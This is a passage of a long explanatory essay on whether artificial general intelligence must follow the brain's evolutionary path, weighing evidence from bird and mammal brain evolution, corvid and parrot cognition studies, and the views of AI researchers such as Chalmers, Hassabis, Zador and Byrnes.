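# Is there only one path to high intelligence? What evolution on Earth can and cannot show about artificial general intelligence

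## The argument from one evolutionary history

The single-path claim is that only one route leads to high intelligence, the one that brains on Earth took. It comes up mostly in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Brains are the only systems known to have reached general intelligence without a designer, and some people infer that a machine will have to share the brain's architecture, or repeat something like its history, to get there too. The evidence for this inference comes from biology, so a few biological terms need defining first.

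### The biology in brief

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that send signals to one another. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, calls neurons the computational units of the brain and notes that animals with more of them tend to show more advanced cognition, even when the species are only distantly related. The most relevant part of the vertebrate brain here is the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The mammalian pallium includes the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons with similar circuits repeated across it. Birds also have a pallium, but its neurons sit in interconnected clusters. Humans have the same cortical layers as other mammals but, according to Lancaster, roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes.

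Any two species share a last common ancestor, the most recent population from which both descend. A trait that both inherited from that ancestor is a homology. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (Thanukos, 2008) gives the example of the human hand and the five-toed foot of a lizard, which both go back to an ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. In convergent evolution, separate lineages, or lines of descent, evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Squid and humans both have complex eyes with lenses, though their last common ancestor may have had no more than a few light-sensitive cells.

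Two similar cases count as two pieces of evidence about what works if they are convergent, but only as one if they are homologous. Which they are can depend on the part being compared. Squid and humans evolved their eyes separately, yet both inherited Pax6, a gene that helps control eye development, from a shared ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. The same difficulty arises with the pallium. A study of turtle and gecko brains, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, concludes that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals probably already had all the main subdivisions of the pallium. But only mammals have the six-layered neocortex, so whether birds and mammals have the same kind of brain depends on how finely one describes it.

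### The older argument: evolution shows that AI is feasible

Evolutionary history served a more modest argument first. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued from the 1970s onwards that intelligent animals stand to machine intelligence as birds, bats and insects once stood to aircraft: they showed that the thing could be done before any engineer had done it. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into premises. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a version that runs, in substance, as follows:

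1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Chalmers (2010) defines the terms loosely in *The Singularity*. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries, and "human-level" to mean at least as intelligent as an average human. Shulman and Bostrom set a higher standard, requiring systems to match or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest. Chalmers also adds the proviso "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

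The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that evolution works without foresight, so beings with foresight should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. He also notes that the premise could fail if evolution needed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the possibility of luck at length, because anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however much luck that took.

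Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show which method will produce AI. Chalmers writes that such arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained" and names four candidates: simulating a brain neuron by neuron, evolving a population of programs, writing the program directly, and machine learning. He doubts that direct programming will be the method that succeeds, but he does not rule out any of the others. Of the four, only neuron-by-neuron simulation copies a brain, and only evolving programs repeats anything like a brain's history.

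Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about evolution itself. Its success implies that running evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate variants and keep the better ones) is one way to produce intelligence, but not that it is "the only way or the easiest way". They therefore separate two arguments. In the first, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom judged in 2012 that the computing power for a straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even after another century of growth at the historical rate. In the second, evolution's success only suggests that the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers may solve it by any method. The same logic applies to the brains that evolution produced, which show that one design works but not that it is the only one.

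This is an existence proof, a case showing that something is possible. An existence proof can be conclusive without being evidence for or against other ways of doing the same thing.

### From "this route works" to "only this route works"

The single-path argument starts from the same history and ends somewhere much stronger:

1. High intelligence arose on Earth.
2. It arose through brains of a certain kind.
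3. Nothing else has reached it.
4. So AGI needs a design of that kind.

The first premise is safe if "high" means human. The second is incomplete until someone specifies the kind of brain and the level of description. On the third, Lancaster reports tool use and long-term memory in octopuses and signs of self-recognition in dolphins, but no animal other than humans that builds recursive sentences (sentences nested inside sentences) or shows a human child's readiness to ask questions. A machine of a different design could later falsify this premise.

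Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about what has happened and the conclusion is about what can happen. History shows that high intelligence is possible with the brain-like design in question, but the conclusion requires that it be impossible without that design. Nobody has yet seen a case of high intelligence without the design, and how strongly this supports the conclusion depends on how many real opportunities there were to see one.

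The gap in the argument is easier to see when the same steps are applied to other features. Every creature with human-level intelligence so far has had lungs, warm blood and a liver, so the argument would also show that AGI needs a liver. Nobody believes this, but nothing in the four lines above rules it out, because when there is only one case of success, every feature of that case accompanies the success.

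Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts that the field works from "a sample of one" and proposes a necessity test. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. A property counts as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of that standard across some non-trivial class of domains. This excludes incidental features of humans, such as having a liver. Observation alone can't settle whether a property passes the test, because there is no second general intelligence without it to examine. Bakshi relies instead on agreement between disciplines, asking for support from at least two independent traditions of evidence. Bakshi arrives at twenty-three requirements and seems right to present them as candidates, some of which may not survive further work.

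The history of flight shows what better evidence would look like. Defenders of non-brain-like AI often say that airplanes do not flap their wings. George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, finds this ironic, since the idea that flight does not require flapping came from watching eagles soar. He suggests that an inventor who ignored birds altogether might write down an objective for flight and end up with a catapult. This is a good argument for studying birds, but engineers also needed to know which features of birds to keep. Birds, bats and insects all have wings and all flap them, so a count of flying species would have suggested that both wings and flapping were necessary. Soaring eagles showed that an animal could stay up without flapping, and aerodynamics explained why the wing was the part that mattered. There is no comparable theory for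 intelligence, and even the neocortex remains obscure. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, counts dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do.

George recommends looking to the brain first, but does not claim that AGI must work like it. He writes that "AGI has one existence proof — our brains", and concludes that it is sensible to take lessons from them. He thinks evolution found, by trial and error, a good set of inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that let a system learn from little data.

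A premise like "evolution tried the alternatives, and they failed" would close the gap in the argument. Evolution has no aims, so "tried" can only mean that variants of other designs arose and natural selection acted on them. If those variants covered the designs available to engineers and fell short because of the designs themselves, it would be reasonable to conclude that only this route works.

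The premise draws on a respectable principle, that only certain solutions to a problem are accessible to evolution. LibreTexts' *Signs of evolution*, a teaching text, uses this principle to explain convergence. Flying vertebrates of similar size face the same physics, so they end up with similar wings. If high intelligence had evolved many times from unrelated beginnings, always with the same design, that would be fairly strong evidence of a narrow path. Even then, the evidence would cover only designs accessible to evolution. Evolution has to modify what is already there, and pterodactyls, birds and bats all evolved wings from forelimbs inherited from a four-legged ancestor. A design that no lineage could reach by small, useful steps would never have been tried, however well it might work once built.

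The designs that evolution did try may not have had a fair test. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection does not favor intelligence as such. Extra intelligence uses energy and slows maturation, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of selection acts on other things, such as the race between immune systems and parasites. Lineages also get stuck at local optima, designs that every small change makes worse, which an engineer could notice and avoid. So we can't tell from the outside whether a lineage that never became very intelligent had a design with no further potential or had no use for the potential it had. Humans may also have kept a second species from evolving into the niche of the dominant tool-user by already occupying it.

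A smaller version of the same dispute appeared in the comments on a 2025 forum post, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, where readers argued over whether a very small network could reason in general ways. One commenter held that the human brain shows that a certain scale is roughly sufficient for higher reasoning, but not that it is necessary. Another replied that a chimpanzee-sized brain with this architecture is evidently not enough. Evidence for necessity has to be of this kind, a case with less of the feature in which the ability is missing. But this case covers only one architecture, so it leaves open what a different one could do at that size.

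The absence of highly intelligent species with other designs can still support the single-path claim. It does so if many lineages with other designs had a long time to evolve high intelligence and would have benefited from it. The support is stronger the more such lineages there were and the more independent they were of one another.

### What depends on the answer

If AGI requires some feature of brains, then building it depends on finding out how that feature works, and laboratories that ignore neuroscience are wasting effort. Chollet (2019) gives a version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, saying that if a universal algorithm of intelligence exists and human intelligence implements it, reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest way to it. Nobody has established that both conditions hold, and even if they do, the shortest way need not be the only one.

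Researchers also disagree about how much of the brain is worth copying. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reviews the argument that the brain is needlessly complex, so AI should borrow only high-level functions such as reasoning. One objection is that nobody can identify those functions from outside. The neuroscientist Randal Koene compares the attempt to reverse-engineering a processor by watching five hand-picked programs run on it. In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) supports the focus on function. He proposes six operations that any adaptive system must perform, including selecting what to attend to and judging what is good or bad for itself, and holds that they require no particular physical material.

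The answer also affects how soon AGI could come, though the single-path claim can support either longer or shorter estimates. Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text and usually then trained further on tasks and human feedback. Someone who accepts the single-path claim has reason to discount their progress, because even models with high scores would fall short of AGI. Byrnes still thinks AGI could be fairly close. He expects it in "probably 5–25 years", from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered, and guesses that training such a system from scratch might take about one consumer gaming graphics card. Once the system does anything impressive, he thinks, turning it into superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. If he is right, tens of thousands of actors could train such a system, so governments that monitor a handful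 of giant data centres would be watching the wrong place.

Byrnes offers the human cortex as his existence proof, and it supports the claim that a learning algorithm this powerful exists. His belief that language models will never reach AGI is a separate claim, which he says he does not argue for in that essay. If he is wrong about language models, progress in present systems is direct progress towards AGI, and forecasts should reflect it.

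To judge the single-path claim, we first need to state which path it names. We then count how often high intelligence arose independently, first in birds and mammals and then in more distant lineages, correcting for shared ancestry and for the fact that observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Next, we calculate how much this evidence should change our belief in the claim and consider what carries over to engineering. Finally, we check whether present AI systems count as another case and how closely their internal solutions resemble those of brains.

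## State which path is claimed

People who accept the single-path argument agree that high intelligence arose through a certain kind of brain, but they can mean different things by that. Some mean its cells, others its wiring, and others the order in which its abilities evolved. A discovery that refutes one of these claims may not affect the others.

### Five things the path could be

The most literal version of the claim is that only living neurons can produce high intelligence. An AGI of any design running on silicon chips would refute it, and so would a working simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer. Few AI researchers seem to hold this view. Those who want hardware that resembles nerve tissue mostly want it because brains use so little power. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) puts the human brain at about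 20 watts, which comes to roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. It puts the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. That is a big difference in energy use, but it doesn't show that silicon can't produce high intelligence.

An anatomical claim, such as that high intelligence requires a layered cortex, is easier to test because a microscope can show whether a brain has one. Any highly intelligent animal or machine without a layered cortex would refute the claim. Birds, whose pallium is clustered, are the obvious candidates, though whether a crow qualifies depends on the threshold for high intelligence.

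The path could also be a circuit plan, meaning which kinds of unit connect to which, however they are arranged in space. A highly intelligent system that lacked some specified feature of the wiring would refute this claim. One such feature is recurrence, in which connections loop back so that earlier activity influences later activity. Zador and colleagues point out that brains rely on recurrence, while large language models use feedforward networks, in which signals travel one way. If such a model became an AGI, recurrence would look unnecessary, unless feeding the model's output back in as input counts as a loop. Anyone who defends the claim should decide beforehand whether it does.

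The claimed path could also be a learning algorithm, the rule by which experience changes the system. An AGI that learned by a rule brains don't use would refute this version of the claim, but nobody knows the brain's rule in enough detail to make the comparison. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. If the brain does something similar, present networks may already be on the path. If the rule is described as loosely as "predict, then correct the errors", almost any learning system is on the path, and the claim rules out very little.

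The last candidate is the historical order in which abilities evolved. Animals were sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years before any of them did mathematics, and perhaps machines have to acquire abilities in that order too. A machine that reached AGI without first matching an animal's physical skills would refute this. Machines have already acquired language out of order. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* that language and abstraction turned out much easier than researchers had expected, since they had thought one, two or three more breakthroughs might be necessary. Someone could still claim that machines need physical competence at some point before AGI, but that claim is about an ability machines still lack, not about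 the order in which they acquire abilities.

### How strong the claim is

Each of these claims comes in three strengths. The logical version is that no other route is possible, even in principle. The feasibility version is that other routes exist but would take more computing power, data or time than anyone will have. The forecasting version is only that nobody will complete another route first, though other routes may be feasible.

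A lookup table refutes the logical version of the claim. The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions, according to Hassabis in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). If a table listed the best move for every position, a program that only looked up moves in it would play perfect Go without neurons, a cortex, learning or an evolutionary past. A table could handle conversation in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^4,699 possible sequences of 1,000 words, and a table with a good continuation for each would produce sensible replies in any conversation of that length.

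The philosopher Ned Block described a machine like this in 1981 to argue that intelligent behavior is not enough for intelligence. He may be right, but a machine is an AGI because of the work it can do, and a big enough table could do that work. The table is possible in principle even if only brains could work out its entries, because the right entries could get there by luck. Needing brains to fill it in would still be a good practical reason not to try building one.

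The logical version can hold if intelligence is defined in terms of the brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a test that a system passes only if its behavior matches and its internal representations (the patterns of activity that encode information) differ from a brain's no more than one individual's differ from another's. If "AGI" meant a system that passes this test, every AGI would have brain-like representations, but only because of the definition. Feather and colleagues intend the test for models of the brain and allow that the brain may not be the upper limit of intelligence.

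The Go table could not be built, because the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms and each would have to store 10^90 rows. A system that anyone can build has to exploit regularities in the task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016, learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. Designs that fit a realistic budget are a tiny part of the possible designs, and the feasibility version is the claim that all of them are brain-like. Whether that is true depends on how much computing power and data the alternatives need, which a thought experiment cannot show. Whoever makes the claim should state a budget, because a company that spends billions on chips may be able to build a design that a university cannot.

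If only a tiny fraction of possible designs work, it doesn't follow that only one does. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that the space of possible solutions is "vast and likely only very sparsely populated". That is a good reason to study the brain, since it is one solution. But if there were 10^100 designs and only one in 10^50 worked, there would still be 10^50 working designs, even though blind search would almost never find one.

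If solutions are sparse, that supports the forecasting version more, since people who start near a known solution may reach one sooner. Huyck and Mitchell (2018), in *CABots and Other Neural Agents*, recommend following human neural and cognitive functioning because it saves engineers from having to search for mechanisms that are good enough. But who gets there first also depends on money. Most AI investment currently goes into transformers, the network design behind large language models, and they could get there first even if a brain-like route were easier. The feasibility version is the one worth arguing about, because if true, it would mean that a laboratory's present route cannot work.

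### What the best-known proponents claim

Researchers cited for the view that AGI should be brain-like mostly claim less than the feasibility version. Hassabis and colleagues follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing a system's goals, the algorithm that achieves them, and its physical implementation. They want to learn from the brain's goals and algorithms and consider the implementation less relevant. They call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". One of their examples is DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which stored moments of past play and trained on them again later. The idea came from theories of how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, replays recent experience to the neocortex, but the program contained nothing like a hippocampal cell.

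Hassabis made similar statements in 2026. In the conversation with Manyika, he calls the brain the only existence proof of general intelligence, and for that reason defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, a higher bar than being able to do most intellectual work. He thus uses the brain as the standard for what AGI must do, but he has no doubt that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, will be the backbone of the system. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that one or two more big breakthroughs are probably necessary, in areas such as continual learning and memory, and noted that the brain stores only what is important. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he later shortened his forecast for AGI from three to five years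 to two to three.

Zador and colleagues, a group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, start from the premise that understanding neural computation "will reveal fundamental ingredients of intelligence". They propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They suggest working up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. They expect most of the work towards general AI to be in matching animals' perception and movement, and the step from there to human level to be much smaller. This comes close to a claim about the order of stages, but they present it as a strategy, and they say the greatest challenge is deciding which details of the brain to disregard.

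They also answer engineers who say that nobody studies birds to build better planes. AI aims at human-level intelligence, whereas aeronautics doesn't aim at bird-level flight. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to watch birds. This seems right, but it means the value of copying depends on the goal. The more AGI means doing intellectual work rather than moving through the world like an animal, the less the argument applies.

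In a lecture reported by Stony Brook University, Anthony Zador, the lead author, made a stronger point about aircraft, saying that a century of improvement doesn't mean airplanes will ever fly to the moon. This is a feasibility claim, but only about scaling up present systems. It leaves open what would work instead, and the rockets that did reach the moon are even less like birds than airplanes are. Similarly, the researchers described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* are convinced that evolution gave human minds some basic element of intelligence that training on text can't recreate. Even if they are right about language models, an engineer could still supply the missing element in a way that doesn't resemble the brain.

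*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop in which Zador took part, makes the clearest recent claim of necessity. It hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It defines an embodied system as one that acts on an environment, receives feedback from it and keeps an identity over time. Such a system may be a simulation, so the hypothesis does not require a particular material. Part of the case is that all the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, but, as with the liver, that alone does not make a body necessary. A better argument is that interaction gives an agent experience from which it can learn what its actions cause. The hypothesis is hard to refute, however, because the paper distinguishes "actual" general intelligence from a "simulated" kind that language models may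 already show, and a bodiless machine that did every intellectual job well could always be classed as simulated.

Steven Byrnes comes closest to a single-path claim about algorithms. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, which predates *Foom & Doom 1*, he defines brain-inspired AGI as copying or reinventing the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms, but not details such as spiking neurons. His main example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that produces a rhythm. Decades of research have not fully explained how the cluster works, yet an engineer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes thinks the neocortex is similar, with a horribly complicated implementation but a useful function that people can understand and program. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where evolution may have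 added many instincts with no tidy rationale, and he calls his expectation that the cortical algorithm will lead to AGI within decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He isn't very worried about energy, and estimates in the comments that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage.

Researchers can agree that the brain is the right guide and still disagree about the order of stages. Byrnes and Zador both draw on biology, but their plans are nearly opposite. Zador and colleagues would start with worms and work upwards. Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. He argues that any detail of the worm could be an accident or an adaptation to some rare event, while human intelligence is a known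 set of abilities to aim for.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks all mammal brains share one scalable core architecture. He sees nothing special in the human brain except settings that suit it to a larger size, and credits the rest of our advantage to culture, which lets each person learn from many earlier lifetimes. He thinks simple learning algorithms produce general intelligence once they are big enough and have enough training. His single-path claim is very permissive, because he thinks birds and octopuses arrived at similar algorithms through different structures, and that artificial networks have largely done so too, partly by imitation. He believes the brain's learning rule resembles backpropagation and works better. If he is right, there is one path, and the companies building large language models are already on it.

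The economist Robin Hanson suggests that there may be no core architecture. He compares the brain to a microbe's metabolism, which stays adaptable by making many more enzymes than it needs at any one time. In a toy problem he describes, four logic gates can produce any of the required mappings from inputs to outputs, but evolution finds new mappings easily only when it has a surplus, such as sixteen gates. A general brain might likewise be a very large toolbox of mental modules, with simple ways of searching for useful combinations. If so, there would be no single design to copy, and AI would improve as people collected more and better tools. More than one toolbox would probably work, since the redundancy that makes a metabolism adaptable means that many different sets of enzymes can do the same job.

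Cannell and Hanson can both explain some of the same facts. Hanson says that people can lose half a brain without losing much performance, and infers that the remaining tools combine in other ways. Cannell's uniform learning machine would show the same resilience by retraining what is left. Learning whether the cortex runs one algorithm everywhere or many different ones would help decide between the two views.

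### When two brains count as the same

Cannell can call bird, octopus and mammal brains similar while an anatomist calls them very different, and neither has to be wrong about the animals. Philosophers have discussed this problem since the 1960s as multiple realizability, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state or ability. Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the theory that each mental state is identical to a particular brain state. An octopus can presumably feel pain, and its brain is very unlike a mammal's, so pain is probably not a single physical state that both share. If high intelligence is like pain in this respect, the claim that it requires one particular anatomy or material is probably false.

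Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro reply that philosophers find multiple realization too easily, because any two things differ somehow. On this view, a difference counts only if it affects how the thing does its job. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of geared arms are two ways of opening a bottle because they get the cork out by different means, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design are not. Real cases are therefore rarer than Putnam's followers supposed.

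Humans, crows and octopuses show how much the level of description matters:

| Level | Human | Crow | Octopus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Living neurons | Living neurons | Living neurons | One path |
| Anatomy | Six-layered neocortex | Clusters of neurons in the pallium | No pallium, and many neurons in the arms | Several paths |
| Function | Learning, memory, problem-solving | Learning, memory, problem-solving | Learning, memory, problem-solving | One path |

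The animals are the same in every row, but the answer changes from one path to several and back to one. The bottom row leaves out what only humans do, such as building recursive sentences, so the table compares routes to considerable intelligence, not to human intelligence. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a speculative essay, uses much the same comparison to argue that intelligence is one thing, which any system with enough computing power will develop. Its evidence is that primates, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) behave in recognizably similar ways despite their different brains. Someone else could cite the same three groups as proof that there are many routes, and would disagree with the essay only about whether "route" refers to the behavior or to the brain that produces it.

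The corkscrew test also makes the middle row less decisive than it looks. Byrnes suspects that a column of human cortex does a similar calculation to a column of rat cortex, or to an equivalent bundle of cells in a bird's pallium that isn't arranged as a column. If so, layers and clusters are like steel and aluminum. Whether crows are a second path depends on whether their clusters compute differently, and we can't determine that from anatomy alone. An engineer can't copy anything from the function row either, since it lists only what the machine should be able to do. Claims about circuits and learning algorithms could guide an engineer, but the table has no rows for them because nobody can yet fill them in for all three animals.

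## Count the independent cases: birds and mammals

Neuroscientists can now partly fill in the missing row on circuits for two of those three animals. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and probably looked something like a lizard. If both lineages became intelligent after they split, there are at least two independent cases to learn from. This requires that some birds are about as capable as intelligent mammals, and that they did not inherit the relevant circuits from that ancestor.

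### What ravens, crows and parrots can do

The broadest comparison comes from Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted a test battery previously used on chimpanzees, orangutans and human children. Eight hand-raised ravens took the 15 tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age, though one bird stopped cooperating in the second round. In most tasks, an experimenter hid some food and the raven pecked at the cup or object it chose. Pika and colleagues compared the ravens' scores with those of the apes.

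| Scale | Example of a task | Ravens compared with apes |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Find the food after the experimenter swaps the cups | Lower |
| Quantity | Choose the card with more pieces of food | Similar |
| Causality | Choose the cup that rattles | Slightly lower |
| Communication | Find the food by following a pointing finger | Slightly lower |
| Theory of mind | Choose the cup that a person is trying to open | Similar |
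| Social learning | Open a device after watching someone do it | No clear difference |

Pika and colleagues conclude that the ravens matched the apes in everything except spatial skills, and that they did as well at four months as at sixteen. The comparison is rough because the study tested only eight ravens. On causality, for example, the confidence interval for the gap between ravens and chimpanzees includes zero, but the true gap could also be fairly large.

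The battery also does not distinguish species very well. Macaques and baboons scored about as well as the great apes on most of it, and children of two and a half did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though much better on the social ones. Some of the labels overstate what the tasks measure, and Pika and colleagues themselves say that following someone's gaze is not the same as having a theory of mind. The safest reading is that ravens fall somewhere in the range of monkeys and apes.

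A low score can be misleading too. Four species of parrot took a similar battery of tests and performed at chance on every scale, although parrots do well in many other experiments. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds' familiarity with their testers may explain some of this. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, while the parrots worked with people they knew less well or not at all. The ravens' spatial scores were also weak, which is odd for birds that hide food and find it later. The team wonders whether the ravens saw the experimenter as a rival for the food.

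Testing working memory gives a narrower but more precise comparison. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds and use it, and in humans its capacity correlates with intelligence. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a task that other researchers had given to monkeys. The crows saw two to five colored squares, then a blank screen, then the same squares with one color changed, and had to peck the changed square. They were right about 95 percent of the time with two squares, 82 percent with three, 76 percent with four and 57 percent with five.

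Balakhonov and Rose put the crows' capacity at about four items, the same as the monkeys' and the usual figure for healthy people. Four is generous, since their calculation for four squares gives 3.1, but 3.1 is still within the range that the same kind of calculation gives for monkeys and humans. Estimates for pigeons are one or two items. In crows, as in monkeys, each half of the visual field had a largely separate capacity, so extra squares on one side barely affected memory for squares on the other.

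Planning requires the ability to give up something now for something better later. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes an experiment by Irene Pepperberg and Virginia Rosenberger with Griffin, an African grey parrot. Griffin first learned that tokens stood for pieces of cashew. The experimenter then showed him two cups, one with an extra token, moved the fuller cup out of reach and told him to wait. If he touched the nearer cup, he got fewer pieces than if he waited. The delay varied unpredictably from ten seconds to fifteen minutes. Griffin waited in most trials, sometimes for the full fifteen minutes, and seldom waited when the fuller cup was already within reach. In an older experiment, where real food piled up in front of them until they started eating, African greys had lasted two or three seconds. Griffin is only one bird, but the contrast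 suggests that the older test measured the temptation of visible food more than self-control.

The raven battery included tool-use tasks, which counted towards the causality score. A raven had to choose between two strips of cloth, or between two strings. Only one would bring the food closer when pulled, because the other had a gap in it or the food lay beside it.

### Whether the tests measure something general

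Balakhonov and Rose take seriously the objection that each species may be good only at what its way of life demands. For example, researchers tested tool use in New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild, and memory for hidden food in scrub jays, which hide food. An animal could have a specialized mechanism for either ability without having general intelligence.

They reply that corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays) also succeed at tasks unlike anything in their lives. Some have learned the abstract concepts "same" and "different", and did better than monkeys on an identical task. A wild crow has no obvious need to remember which of four squares changed color. Ravens rarely use tools in nature, yet they came close to the apes on a set of tests that included choosing between tools. None of this shows that crows have a single general ability like the one IQ tests are meant to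 measure, since nobody has a test of that kind that works across species. But they seem more likely to have a fairly flexible system that can handle all of these tasks than a separate adaptation for each.

Even with a good general test, birds would be a second case of considerable intelligence at most, because the evidence is about abilities that apes and monkeys also have.

### Small brains with many neurons

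The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine, in *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) discusses a cleaner example, in which Kabadayi and colleagues put food inside a transparent tube open at both ends. An animal that grabs straight for the food hits the wall of the tube, so it has to restrain itself and go round to an opening. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains have more than 25 times the volume, and jackdaws beat capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large.

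Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons more tightly. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes the corvids, and compared them with published figures for mammals. According to Chappell, these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and a larger share of them are in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data to compare the pallium with the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, while songbirds have 0.98 and mammals have 0.26.

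These ratios allow a rough comparison of a raven with a chimpanzee. If the number of neurons in a primate brain rises in proportion to the brain's size, a raven has about 2/25, or 8 percent, as many neurons as a chimpanzee. If the pallium and cerebellum together hold nearly all of a brain's neurons, the pallium has about half of a songbird's neurons and a fifth of a mammal's. The raven would then have about a fifth as many neurons in its pallium as the chimpanzee. Dense packing therefore makes up for much of the difference in brain size, but not all of it.

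Rössler and Auersperg say that corvids and parrots have neuron counts in the pallium comparable to those of primates. On this estimate, that is more plausible for monkeys than for chimpanzees. Either the tests don't measure much of what a chimpanzee does with its additional neurons, or each neuron contributes more to cognition in birds. Chappell suggests that signals may travel faster between tightly packed neurons. Bird neurons also use less energy, at least in pigeons, where each uses about a third as much glucose as a mammal's.

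Corvids and parrots could count as two cases. Rössler and Auersperg report that corvids' bodies grew and their brains grew even more, whereas parrots ended up with relatively large brains partly because their bodies shrank. These are two separate events if we are counting how often evolution produces clever animals, but they are closer to one if we are asking which brain designs work, because both groups started with the bird pallium.

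### Inheritance or separate evolution

Anatomists once thought that birds, unlike mammals, weren't intelligent. They mistook nearly the whole bird forebrain for enlarged basal ganglia, deep brain structures that they associated with instinctive movement. On this view, birds could have reflexes but very little capacity to learn.

Harvey Karten, then an anatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, undermined this account in the 1960s by tracing the connections in pigeon brains. He concentrated on the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR, a large mass of neurons in the bird pallium. The DVR looks nothing like a neocortex, but its wiring is similar. In both, some neurons receive sensory signals from deeper in the brain, others pass them around within the pallium, and others send the results to regions that control behavior. In an influential 1969 paper, Karten concluded that birds and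 mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor.

A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos instead of adult brains and came to the opposite conclusion. The neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Puelles argued that they therefore can't be the same structure, and that their similar adult circuits must have evolved separately.

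Each side had a reasonable test for homology, and the tests disagreed. Genes seemed likely to settle it, because a cell type that both groups inherited should still use many of the same genes in both. The results were mixed:

- Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, describe neurons in the chicken pallium that use the chicken versions of genes specific to particular layers of the mammalian neocortex, which favored Karten.
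- *From sauropsids to mammals and back* discusses a comparison of 5,130 genes in adult chickens and mice. It found a weak but statistically significant match between part of the chicken's DVR and layer IV of the mouse neocortex.
- *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* examined six genes typical of the deep layers of the neocortex. Two of them followed the pattern that Karten's view predicts, and four did not.

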